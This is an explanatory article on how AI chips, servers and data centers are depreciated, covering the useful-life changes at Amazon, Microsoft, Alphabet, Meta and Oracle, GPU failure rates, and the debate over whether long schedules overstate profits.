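# Depreciation and Useful Life of AI Chips and Data Centers

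## Useful life in company accounts and how cloud companies lengthened it

Depreciation is the part of an asset's cost that a company charges against its profit in a given year. In the AI industry, the assets are servers built around graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip), the network equipment that connects the servers, and the data centers that house them. The annual charge depends on how long the company expects to use each asset. For AI servers, that estimate now changes reported profits by billions of dollars. The estimate also matters to lenders who accept chips as collateral and to forecasters who need a price for computing.

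### One server, three schedules

Suppose a company buys a server for $40,000. The purchase is capital expenditure (capex), money spent on assets that last more than a year. The company pays upfront but deducts the cost from its profit gradually. Under straight-line depreciation, it deducts the same amount each year of the server's useful life, which is how long it tells investors it expects to use the server.

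| Useful life | Yearly charge | Value left in the accounts after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13,333 | $13,333 |
| 4 years | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 6 years | $6,667 | $26,667 |

The charges add up to $40,000 whatever useful life a company assumes. But a company that assumes six years instead of three reports $6,667 more profit per server in each of the first three years, even though the machine and the cash are the same.

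Companies depreciate an asset's cost minus its residual value, the amount they expect to get for it at the end of its useful life. If a company plans to sell a $40,000 server for $10,000 after three years, it depreciates $30,000, or $10,000 a year. When a company finds that an asset is worth less than its value in the accounts, it takes a one-time charge called a write-down.

US accounting rules can let a company avoid a write-down even when its equipment would sell for less than its value in the accounts. Rajgopal describes the test in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026). The company adds up the cash it expects from using and eventually disposing of the equipment, without discounting cash that arrives later. Only if the total is below the value in the accounts does the company write the equipment down to fair value, which is what a buyer would pay today. Suppose a server is in the accounts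 at $20,000 and would sell for $12,000. If the company expects $21,000 in cash from it, there is no write-down. If the expected cash falls to $19,000, the company takes an $8,000 charge immediately. Companies usually test groups of assets together, so a few bad chips in a profitable group may never trigger a write-down.

The hyperscalers (the largest owners of data centers, here Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) generally follow the industry habit of charging the same amount each year, called straight-line depreciation. US rules accept any systematic and rational method, including methods that charge more in the early years, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025). A company that charged 40 percent of the remaining value each year would book $16,000 for the server in the first year, then $9,600, then $5,760. The article suggests that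 this pattern may suit AI hardware better because resale prices fall steeply at first.

Depreciation also lags well behind spending. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 shows $115.9 billion of additions to property and equipment, against $38.5 billion of depreciation, amortization and similar charges. Part of the gap arises because a company starts to depreciate an asset only when it puts the asset into service. Alphabet had $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of 2025, up from $50.6 billion a year earlier, according to its property note on the filings site edgar.tools (2026).

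### Useful life, working life and economic life

Useful life is an accounting figure that is easy to confuse with a chip's working life or its economic life. Working life is the time until the chip fails and nobody repairs it. Economic life is the time during which running the chip brings in more than it costs, including as a cost what its power and space could earn in another use.

A server's working life, economic life and useful life can end at different times. A five-year-old server may still run perfectly, but its economic life is over if a newer model in the same rack would earn far more from the same electricity. If the owner chose a six-year schedule, the server's useful life has another year to run, and the accounts still carry $6,667 of its cost.

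In much of the public argument, people cite one kind of chip lifespan to dispute another. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) gives the usual figures as seven to nine years physically, six on the books, and three according to pessimists. All of these could be true at once. Rajgopal concludes that old chips that still work do not prove a company's depreciation right. Nor does a low resale price prove it wrong, because depreciation spreads a past cost over time and is not meant to track the market price. Rajgopal does treat a large gap between book value and market price as a warning sign.

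### Each company's own estimate

Under both US and international accounting rules, an asset's useful life is the period over which the reporting company expects to use it. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, stresses that it is neither a physical property of the hardware nor an industry constant. Two companies with different workloads, cooling or replacement plans can therefore assign different lives to the same chip without either being wrong.

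Useful lives vary widely among the neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) lists six years at CoreWeave, five at Lambda Labs and four at Nebius. For a $40,000 server with no residual value, annual depreciation would be $6,667, $8,000 or $10,000 respectively.

Residual value can narrow such gaps, as Cooper points out. A company that plans to sell the server after three years for $16,000 charges $8,000 a year, while one that plans to scrap it after six years charges $6,667. The first company's annual charge is only a fifth higher, even though its useful life is half as long, so an outsider who sees only the useful lives will overestimate how much the companies disagree.

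US accounting rules treat a change in useful life as a revised estimate, not the correction of an error, so it affects only future charges. Two years into a four-year schedule, a $40,000 server has $20,000 left to depreciate. If the company extends the life to six years, it spreads that $20,000 over the remaining four, and the annual charge falls from $10,000 to $5,000. Shortening the life raises the annual charge. Two years into a six-year schedule, the same server has $26,667 left, and a company that cuts the life to four years must charge $13,333 in each of the remaining two, double the old rate.

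An extension also shifts profit from later years to earlier ones. A server four years into a five-year schedule has $8,000 left to depreciate, which the company would normally charge this year. If the company extends the schedule to six years, it charges $4,000 this year and $4,000 next year. The benefit seems to have faded over the course of 2024 after Amazon's extension that year. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, which quotes the company's filings, shows that the extension reduced depreciation by $897 million in the first quarter, $786 million in the second and $760 million in the third.

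International rules require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset separately, over that part's own life. For example, an aircraft's frame may have a different life from its other major parts. US rules, which all five hyperscalers report under, do not require this split.

Suppose that $30,000 of the server's price is for GPUs that the company will use for four years, and $10,000 is for a chassis, power supplies and cabling that it will use for eight. If the company depreciates the two groups separately, it records an expense of $8,750 a year for the first four years and $1,250 a year for the next four. If it depreciates the whole server over six years, the expense is $6,667 a year. Cooper considers the hyperscalers' estimates reasonable, but thinks that early charges on AI infrastructure may well be lower than they would be if the parts were depreciated separately. If so,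 a company can choose a defensible average life and still report its costs late.

### From three years to six

Cloud companies began lengthening the useful lives of their servers before the AI boom. Amazon went from three years to four in January 2020. According to SiliconANGLE, it did so because chips were improving more slowly than before and a cloud of Amazon's size could always find customers for older machines. The other hyperscalers also lengthened their servers' useful lives, most of them more than once.

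Secondary tables of these changes disagree, so the source of each figure matters. The year-by-year table in theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation* lists Amazon at six years in 2025 and omits the cut Amazon made that January. It also lists Alphabet at four years from 2017 through 2022, although the trade publication Converge Digest reported that Alphabet moved from three years to four. An unsigned reference page, *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure*, lists a Microsoft revision in fiscal 2025, but the filings that Hudson Labs quotes in *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* show the same range, two to six years, in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026.

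In the table below, the entries for Amazon and Microsoft and for Meta's latest change come from annual reports, some of them as quoted by Hudson Labs. Hudson Labs quotes Meta's report in *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. The entries from *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure* and the trade press are less reliable. A dash means that the source in the last column doesn't give the reason or figure.

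| Company | In force from | Useful life of servers | Reason given | Disclosed effect in the first year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2020 | 3 to 4 years | Servers could earn revenue for longer | – | SiliconANGLE |
| Amazon | January 2022 | 4 to 5 years (network equipment 5 to 6) | Better hardware, software and data center design | Net loss $2.8 billion smaller | Hudson Labs |
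| Amazon | January 2024 | 5 to 6 years | – | Net income $2.5 billion higher | Hudson Labs |
| Amazon | January 2025 | 6 to 5 years, for a subset of servers and network equipment | Faster technical change, particularly in AI | Net income $1.0 billion lower | Hudson Labs |
| Microsoft | July 2022 | 4 to 6 years (network equipment too) | Software that made the equipment more efficient to run; advances in technology | Operating income about $3.7 billion higher | Hudson Labs; effect from *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure* |
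| Alphabet | Before 2023 | 3 to 4 years (some network equipment 3 to 5) | – | – | Converge Digest |
| Alphabet | January 2023 | 4 to 6 years (network equipment 5 to 6) | – | Net income $3.0 billion higher | *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure* |
| Meta | 2022 | 4 to 4.5 years | – | – | *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure* |
| Meta | 2023 | To 5 years, for a subset | – | – | *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure* |
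| Meta | January 2025 | To 5.5 years, for most servers and network equipment | – | Net income $2.59 billion higher | Hudson Labs |
| Oracle | Fiscal 2024 | 4 to 5 years | – | – | *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure* |

Microsoft's figure is operating income, before tax, so it looks somewhat larger beside the others than it should.

The companies did not mention GPUs in their reasons for the extensions. Amazon and Microsoft were describing fleets of mostly ordinary servers, and the longer lives were already in place when the heavy spending on AI began. Microsoft's latest report gives a range of two to six years, which could include a short life for some GPUs, but it does not break the range down by type of machine. Amazon's range at the end of 2025 was five to six years, according to a table of useful lives reproduced by edgar.tools.

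### Amazon and Meta in 2025

Amazon reconsidered its six-year useful life less than a year after adopting it. According to the annual report quoted in the newsletter Deep Quarry, the company completed a new study in the fourth quarter of 2024 and returned a subset of its servers and network equipment to five years from January 1, 2025. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attribute the change to the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in artificial intelligence and machine learning, but do not identify the subset. The 2024 report, as copied on the filings site CapEdge, says that Amazon expected to keep buying this equipment in 2025, so the cut evidently applied to current models as well as old stock.

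Amazon expected the shorter life to reduce its 2025 operating income by $0.7 billion, but the change added $1.4 billion to depreciation that year. The final figure includes equipment that Amazon bought during the year, which probably explains most of the difference. The increase in depreciation grew from $217 million in the first quarter to $280 million in the second and $392 million in the third, which is consistent with that explanation. These amounts are modest for Amazon's cloud division, which had an operating income of $11.4 billion in the third quarter.

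Separately from the cut to five years, Amazon decided, mostly in late 2024, to retire some equipment early. When a company shortens a machine's remaining service to a few months, it must record the machine's remaining cost over those months, which is called accelerated depreciation. Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges in the fourth quarter of 2024, and expected a further $0.6 billion in 2025. It gave the same reason for the early retirements as for the shorter life. The original schedules proved too long for the retired machines, but this is little evidence about the rest of the fleet.

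In the same month, Meta (2025) instead announced with its results that it had raised the useful life of "certain servers and network assets" to 5.5 years, which it expected to reduce 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. The later annual report has "most" in place of "certain" and puts the reduction at $2.92 billion, worth $1.00 a share. Neither wording mentions AI servers, so readers cannot tell how many of Meta's GPUs are on the 5.5-year schedule.

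The two companies' figures are not directly comparable. Amazon's $1.4 billion includes equipment bought during 2025, while Meta's $2.92 billion benefit covers only equipment already in service at the end of 2024.

Amazon shortened its useful life from six years to five, and Meta lengthened its own from a range of four to five years to five and a half, so they ended only half a year apart. On the $40,000 server, annual depreciation is $8,000 at Amazon and $7,273 at Meta. Their businesses also differ. Amazon rents machines to customers who can ask for newer ones, while Meta, as Rajgopal notes, rents no computing power to outsiders and can choose what work its old chips do. Cooper notes that some commentators, though, treat the split as proof that managers pick useful lives to suit their earnings, which is close to the investor Michael Burry's accusation that the hyperscalers understate depreciation.

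### Microsoft's buildings in 2026

In the clearest change of 2026, Microsoft extended the useful life of its data center and office buildings from 15 years to 25, starting in July 2026 with its fiscal year 2027. Chief financial officer Amy Hood attributed the change to "our operating history and expected use of these assets", and a Morningstar analyst forecast a "minimal boost" to margins (CFO Dive, 2026). Microsoft kept the useful life of its servers at two to six years, according to its annual report for the year to June 2026. *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure*, last updated in May 2026, lists no change to server lives that year at any of the five companies.

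Buildings are a substantial part of the total, since servers and network equipment make up only about 60 percent of Alphabet's technical infrastructure. Depreciation on a $100 million building is $6.7 million a year over 15 years and $4 million over 25. Microsoft's change had a larger effect on its reported capex, however, because it altered how leases are classified. A company accounts for a lease much like a purchase, as a finance lease, when the lease gives it most of what an owner would have. One sign of that is a term covering most of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 percent of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as operating leases, which are in effect rent.

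Microsoft's capex figure includes finance leases but not operating leases, according to Hood's remarks in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026). Its expected capex for calendar 2026 therefore fell from $190 billion to $175 billion. Actual spending did not change (Fortune, 2026).

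## How long AI chips keep working and how long they earn money

Whether a six-year useful life is realistic depends on how many chips still work after six years and whether running them is still profitable. Failure data from large computers suggest that most GPUs keep working for much longer than the pessimists claim, though little of the data comes from the newest chips. How long they earn money is harder to estimate, because it depends on rents, power costs and the price of replacements.

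### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

The claim that GPUs wear out within three years goes back to an anonymous remark. In October 2024, an investor who posts as Tech Fund shared a quote from an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google, who thought a GPU in constant heavy use would last "three years at most". Shilov reported the quote in the Tom's Hardware article *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* and warned that the source was unverified. According to Shilov, GPUs that are busy 60 to 70 percent of the time last one or two years, or three at most.

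In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke suspects from the look of the screenshot that the quote comes from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. An expert paid to do this has an incentive to sound certain. Goedecke may be wrong about the source, but the remark included no failure data.

Later writers left out Shilov's warning. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a Princeton policy essay, states that technical analyses "have converged" on a lifespan of one to three years and cites the same architect as evidence of physical wear. It also argues that better chips make old ones obsolete. That may be true, but obsolescence affects how long chips earn money and is no reason to expect them to break.

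Goedecke also collects some evidence that AI chips can last for many years. The head of Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, the Nvidia chips that came out in 2020. The oldest of those servers could have been more than five years old by then. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old AI chips of its own design at full utilization. Both companies have an interest in long chip lives, though, and a server can stay in service while its owner replaces the chips inside it.

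### Interruptions and dead chips

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3, a large language model, on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the generation after the A100. The run had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. Shilov attributes 148 of them to GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory, and scales the total up to a year:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9 percent

This figure measures interruptions, but Shilov treats it as the share of chips that fail each year, which would mean about 27 percent in three years. Thousands of chips work in step during training, so one fault can stop the whole job even if an engineer can clear it by resetting the chip. A single bad chip can also cause several interruptions.

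Counts of replaced chips are rarer. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) recorded both errors and replacements on Delta, a university supercomputer in Illinois. The yearly rates in the table are calculated from its counts.

| Chips | Period | Critical errors | Chips replaced | Replacements per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 A100s | 895 days | 14,821 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 608 H100s | 146 days | 1,821 | 2 | 0.8% |

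The operators logged about 3,700 critical errors for every A100 they replaced. More than half of those errors involved the unit that manages access to memory, and either faulty user programs or faulty hardware can trigger such errors. Both chips can also work around some hardware damage, such as by replacing a bad row of memory with a spare at the next reset.

At Delta's replacement rates, roughly 2 percent of A100s and 5 percent of H100s would need replacing over six years. The H100 figure is based on only two replacements in five months, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent a year. Memory faults caused both H100 replacements, and uncorrectable memory errors were about three times as frequent per chip on H100s as on A100s. Cui and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the H100's larger memory. Delta also used its chips less heavily than many commercial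 operators do, with average utilization of 51 percent for the A100s and 41 percent for the H100s. The count excludes hardware that staff replaced while testing the system before it opened.

The Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee was much larger, with 27,756 of Nvidia's V100s, the generation before the A100. Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024) examined its double-bit errors, in which two bits of the same stored word flip and the job crashes, in *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*. They found 295 such errors between January 2020 and May 2022, on 112 chips, or 0.4 percent of Summit's V100s. Thirty-three chips had more than one error, and the laboratory took 11 of those out of service. It may have removed other chips for other faults, so the total removed could be higher. The monthly number of double-bit errors stayed roughly level, which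 is some evidence that the memory was not wearing out in those years.

The Summit supercomputer ran for almost six years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had planned to dismantle it at the end of 2023 to prepare for its next machine, but extended its life because it was still so productive, according to the laboratory's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024). Its retirement was moved to November 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024*. Goedecke found no sign that Summit ever needed a second set of GPUs. The GPUs in its predecessor, Titan, were less reliable, failing after an average of about 2.8 years, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation.

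### Newer and hotter chips

More recent studies again mostly count interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) includes data from a job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming eight chips per server. Memory is now the leading cause, at 22.9 percent of interruptions. Faulty GPU computation, the former leading cause, now accounts for 7.4 percent, which the engineers credit to fixing specific faults and isolating malfunctioning chips. Operators can evidently reduce interruptions substantially without making any chip last longer.

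*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. A cluster would lose a quarter or more of its chips every year if each failure were a dead GPU, but the rate covers hardware in general, and machines sent to the vendor for repair can return to service.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 B200s, which draw more power than H100s, over 55 days. GPUs dropped out of their servers twice, making up about 12 percent of the failures it counted. The record adds up to only 76 years of chip operation, so even if 1 percent of B200s failed permanently each year, we would expect less than one permanent failure in that time.

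This leaves uncertainty about how long chips that run hotter will last. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and no B200 has been in service for three years. Summit's record is only partly reassuring. Oles and colleagues found that memory errors tended to follow large swings in power use, and that heat mattered little. But Summit was water-cooled, and the errors were also more common on chips that had worked harder over their lifetimes. A GPU that trains AI models continuously could therefore age faster than Summit's did.

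Large owners have better data. Meta tracks how often it swaps out hardware in its Nvidia and AMD machines, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). Swap rates by age and model would be far better evidence of working life than another count of interruptions.

### When to switch a chip off

An owner should keep a working chip running as long as it brings in more than it costs to run. The purchase price doesn't matter for this decision, because switching the chip off won't bring the money back.

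Where power and space are plentiful, the relevant costs of running a chip are those the owner would save by switching it off, mainly electricity, cooling and repairs. An H100 that draws 700 watts might need 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 14 cents an hour.

H100 rents have fallen a long way, but in late 2025 they were still far above the cost of the chip's electricity. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, another essay by Kshirsagar, reports that H100 rents fell from a peak of over $8 an hour to around $2.50, and gives a figure of $2.10 for December 17, 2025, from the price tracker Silicon Data. The A100 rented for $1.35 on the same date. The essay does not separate hourly rentals from longer contracts, which usually cost less per hour because the customer commits in advance. Still, at $2.10, an H100 rented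 for only one hour in ten would earn enough to pay for its electricity around the clock.

Kshirsagar nevertheless argues that rents have fallen to operating cost plus a small margin, and that renters are "just paying to keep the lights on". Electricity alone costs much less than the rent. A broader measure of operating cost, which adds staff, buildings, networks, sales and idle hours, could come much closer. But an owner who switches off one old chip saves few of those other costs, so a rental business can lose money overall while each of its chips is still worth running.

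When a data center has no spare power, an old chip takes up electricity that a newer one could use. The owner should replace the old chip once a new one would earn more from the same power, after subtracting the new chip's cost.

Goedecke estimates that Nvidia's B100, which is two generations newer than the A100, uses roughly twice the power and does roughly five times the work. One B100 can therefore replace two A100s without using more power. If an A100's work sells for $1.35 an hour, the two A100s bring in $2.70 an hour and the B100 would bring in $6.75. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who study the reuse of old GPUs, put the cost of the similar B200 at $75,000, including its share of the server. Spread over four years of continuous use, that is $2.14 an hour, which leaves $4.61 of the B100's revenue. Since this is more than $2.70, the owner would earn more by replacing the A100s, even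 though they still cover their own running costs many times over.

If the price of computing halves, the two A100s bring in $1.35 an hour and the B100 brings in $3.38, or $1.24 after its purchase cost. Keeping the old chips is then slightly better. The two options earn the same when an A100's work sells for about 71 cents an hour. A fall in computing prices can therefore prolong the life of old chips, because a new chip earns less to cover its purchase cost. Kshirsagar argues for early replacement by comparing revenue per kilowatt, which leaves out the price of the new chip.

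The result also depends heavily on how much more efficient the new chip is. Goedecke's figures imply 2.5 times as much work per watt, while Kshirsagar cites a Silicon Data index on which Nvidia's newest chips are about 25 times as efficient. If the difference is 25-fold, the break-even point falls below 5 cents, and the A100s lose at almost any realistic rent.

Rents do not have to rise in line with a chip's performance, either. In December 2025 an H100 rented for 56 percent more than an A100, but Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, 75 percent more than the A100's 400. At those rents, an owner with limited power would have earned slightly less per kilowatt from H100s than from A100s, even before paying for the new chips. An owner short of cash may not be able to upgrade at all. Goedecke expects that in a downturn many companies would keep running the chips they have.

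### A cheap chip that still earns money

A chip's resale price can fall sharply while the chip is still in demand, as the A100's did. Cao and colleagues tracked eBay prices for the 40-gigabyte version, which launched at $12,000 in May 2020 and sold second-hand for $1,900 by March 2026, a fall of 84 percent. Yet in December 2025, A100s rented for $1.35 an hour, many times the cost of their electricity.

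These facts are compatible because a buyer pays only for what the chip will earn from now on. Suppose a used A100 is rented half the time at $1.35 an hour, which brings in about $5,900 a year. If its share of spending on the server, power, space, staff and sales is $4,900 a year, about $1,000 is left. A buyer who expects two more years of this should pay no more than $2,000, even though the chip is still worth running. The costs are invented, but the example shows that a low resale price can reflect thin margins and few remaining years before the chip's economic life is over.

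Some of the gap may come from comparing different products. Cao and colleagues list a used A100 at $5,800 elsewhere in their paper, probably for the 80-gigabyte version, while the rental figure is for an unspecified version. A card on eBay also lacks the server, network and power supply that make a rented one usable. Kshirsagar points out that the companies with this equipment are largely the ones with old chips to sell. If they retired many chips at once, resale prices could therefore fall sharply, even if the chips were still useful.

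Cao and colleagues fit the prices to a curve,

P(t) = P₀ · e^(−(t/τ)^β)

where P₀ is the launch price, t is the chip's age in months, τ sets the time scale and β sets how the rate of decline changes with age. When β is above 1, the chip loses value at an increasing rate. They estimate τ at 61.7 months and β at 4.66 for the A100. On that curve, the chip would have kept 92 percent of its price after three years and 73 percent after four, before falling to about 17 percent by March 2026.

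This is the opposite of what National Law Review described, where resale prices fall steeply at first. But Cao and colleagues had no second-hand prices for the first three to four years, when large cloud companies were still using the chips. They extrapolated the flat early part of their curve, so it is weak evidence against a fast early decline.

The older V100 is closer to the end of its useful life. Its price fell from $10,000 in 2018 to $60 in March 2026. Cao and colleagues stress-tested used V100s, removed unsuitable ones, and ran a cluster of 128 for a year. Running a language model with 70 billion parameters, the cluster produced 0.20 tokens (pieces of text) per second for each dollar of hardware, against 0.06 for a B200 system. But the V100 figure counts only the GPUs, and it drops to about 0.07 when the rest of the hardware is included, which brings the cluster's cost to about $22,000.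 The V100s also use far more electricity per token, so the cluster makes economic sense only where power is cheap.

### Life after frontier training

Companies often stop using a chip for their largest training runs years before they stop using it altogether. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, measures how long a chip design is used for frontier models and calls this the design's "frontier lifespan". It starts when the design goes on sale and ends with the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Epoch counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

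Epoch AI matched 149 frontier models to 14 chip designs. It left out any design used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, since companies might use it again. It chose seven months because 95 percent of the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same design were that long or shorter. The five remaining designs from the V100 onward had a median lifespan of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. The seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years.

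Five designs are a small sample, and leaving out those still in use may bias the median downward. But companies often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes the lifespans look slightly too long. Each lifespan is also measured from the design's release, so a company that bought a chip two years later would get only about 1.9 years of frontier training from a design with the median lifespan.

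The largest training runs need huge numbers of fast, closely connected chips, but most other work does not. Owners can move older chips to smaller training runs, research or inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI assumes the A100's time in frontier training is over, yet customers were still renting A100s in 2026. When Epoch AI widened its count from frontier models to all notable models in its database, the longest lifespan of any chip design from the V100 onward rose from 4.5 years to 6.5. That count still covers only training, so it misses any years a chip spends on inference alone.

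## Whether long useful lives overstate profits and endanger lenders

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, famous for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits by depreciating AI chips too slowly. Burry had bet against AI stocks and stood to gain if other investors believed the accusation. The argument has four steps:

1. The hyperscalers lengthened the useful lives of their servers.
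2. New chips come out so fast that old ones are obsolete within two or three years, which is how Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* summarizes Burry's view.
3. The hyperscalers will therefore understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.
4. They do this on purpose. Burry called it "one of the more common frauds of the modern era".

### Testing Burry's argument

The hyperscalers lengthened the useful lives they assume for their equipment, though mostly before they began spending heavily on AI, and Amazon has since shortened some of those it uses.

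The claim that chips last only two or three years is much weaker. Zeoli notes that Google rented out P100s, an Nvidia chip from 2016, until September 2026, and that Microsoft's cloud kept the V100 for eight years. Some of those chips may have been bought years after the design launched, so they may have been in use for less time than these dates suggest. CoreWeave's August 2026 contract to rent out A100s until 2029 is better evidence, because a customer has committed money to a design that will be nine years old by then. H100 rents on one-year contracts also rose by 38 percent in the five months after October 2025, whereas Burry's argument implies they should have fallen.

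Chip owners and sellers have given similar replies. Nvidia's chief financial officer says that A100s are still fully utilized, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports three points from the research firm Alpine Macro, which are that better software lets an A100 do two to three times as much work as it did at launch, that inference often doesn't need the newest chips, and that Chinese buyers want more chips than they can get. The point about inference seems the strongest. Software improves new chips too, so it may not help old ones compete, and Chinese demand depends partly on a black market.

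In another reply, cited by Blockworks, the analyst Azeem Azhar says that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than the $21 billion the industry recorded in depreciation. But companies calculated that depreciation using the useful lives that Burry disputes. If chips lasted half as long, the charge could nearly double, to well above the revenue. Azhar's comparison also leaves out borrowing costs.

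Burry's total depends heavily on the assumed useful life. Suppose the hyperscalers bought $352 billion of chips at the start of 2026. On a six-year schedule, they would depreciate half of that, $176 billion, by the end of 2028.

| How long the chips really last | Correct charge, 2026 to 2028 | Shortfall on a six-year schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $352 billion | $176 billion |
| 4 years | $264 billion | $88 billion |
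| 5 years | $211 billion | $35 billion |

The $352 billion is an illustrative amount that happens to reproduce Burry's $176 billion figure, but it is plausible. By Zeoli's count, the four largest buyers planned about $670 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone, including buildings. So if chips lasted three years, $176 billion might be too low, but if they last five, the problem is much smaller.

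Burry's argument is at most evidence of a bad estimate. Even a large shortfall would not show fraud, which requires managers to know that the useful life is wrong, for example because they plan to scrap the chips after three years. Cooper grants that nearly all the changes until recently raised profits, which is a good reason for suspicion. But the companies disclosed the changes, often with the effect on profit. Managers who choose too long a life must also explain higher depreciation later, or a loss when they retire equipment early, as Amazon did. This is an imperfect deterrent, because companies can leave such losses out of the adjusted profits they present to investors.

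### Level charges on a chip that earns most when new

Even if six years is the right useful life, straight-line depreciation can make early profits look too high. A chip usually rents for the most when it is new, but the depreciation charge is the same every year, so profits are high at first and lower later.

Zeoli considers an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. Customers rent it for 6,132 hours a year, or 70 percent of the time, and it costs $0.40 an hour to run. Zeoli uses actual market rents for the first three years and $2.35 an hour for the last three.

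The table compares level charges with a front-loaded method called sum-of-the-years'-digits. The numbers from one to six add up to 21, so the company charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21.

| Year | Cash after running costs | Level charge | Profit | Front-loaded charge | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,700 | $25,800 | $11,400 | $21,100 |
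| 2 | $17,800 | $6,700 | $11,100 | $9,500 | $8,300 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,700 | $8,000 | $7,600 | $7,100 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $5,300 | $5,700 | $6,300 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $5,300 | $3,800 | $8,200 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $6,700 | $5,300 | $1,900 | $10,100 |

Both methods charge $40,000 in total. With equal annual charges, profit falls by almost four-fifths between the first year and the sixth. Zeoli prefers the front-loaded method because it follows the cash more closely, but on these figures it is only somewhat better. It corrects much of the first year's excess profit but then overcorrects, so profit rises from the fourth year to the sixth while the cash stays flat.

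The first year is also unusual because the buyer got the chip during a severe shortage, when rents were near their peak. Someone who bought an H100 in October 2025 and rented it out on one-year contracts might have earned more in the second year than the first.

The choice of depreciation method hardly matters for a company that buys the same number of chips every year. With straight-line depreciation, the high profits on its new chips offset the low profits on its old ones. Depreciation equals about 40 percent of the cash the fleet generates under either method. A fast-growing company has mostly new chips. If its fleet grows by 50 percent a year, 61 percent of the chips are no more than two years old, and straight-line depreciation equals only 31 percent of the cash, compared with about 41 percent under the front-loaded method.

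Growth therefore adds about nine percentage points to the reported margin, and the company loses them when growth stops. The effect doesn't depend much on the exceptional rents of 2023. If a chip earned the same total but the cash it brought in fell by a steady 18 percent a year, equal yearly depreciation charges would still take only about 33 percent in the growing fleet.

This is a better criticism than Burry's because it holds even if chips last longer than three years and managers are honest. Rental-car companies base depreciation on used-car prices and revise it quarterly, according to Zeoli. As a practical remedy, chip owners could do something similar with rents and resale prices.

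### What outsiders can learn from Meta

In November 2026, Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to see how much an outsider can find out, and published the assumptions in a spreadsheet. Meta has said more than its rivals about how many chips it has, and its figures are easier to interpret because it doesn't rent computing power to other companies.

Rajgopal argues that the debate mixes three separate questions: whether a company spreads the cost of its chips over too many years, how much it must spend just to keep its position, and whether the investment earns more than the money costs. A company could depreciate its chips correctly and still do badly on the other two. Suppose Meta depreciates a chip correctly and earns a 4 percent return on it. If its investors could earn 8 percent elsewhere at similar risk, the chip was a poor investment, even though the accounts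 show a profit.

It is especially hard for investors to estimate how much a company must spend to stay competitive. They often use depreciation as an estimate, but if rivals keep buying better chips, the company may have to replace its own before they wear out. Its necessary spending would then exceed its depreciation. Falling computing prices reduce the necessary spending, because the company can replace the same capacity for less than it originally paid.

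Market prices are also inconclusive for Meta, whose chips rank advertisements, among other things, and may be worth far more to Meta than to any buyer. Only Meta can estimate that value, but Rajgopal warns that managers' forecasts tend to be optimistic.

Rajgopal therefore wants Meta to publish a table of its fleet that investors can audit. The table would be most useful if it showed the number of chips by model and year of purchase, with their cost, remaining book value and retirements. Investors could then check whether Meta's chips stay in use for 5.5 years.

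### AI labs that rent their chips

An AI lab that rents its chips pays for their depreciation through the rent. If owners came to expect the chips to have shorter useful lives, they would need to recover their cost sooner and would try to charge more.

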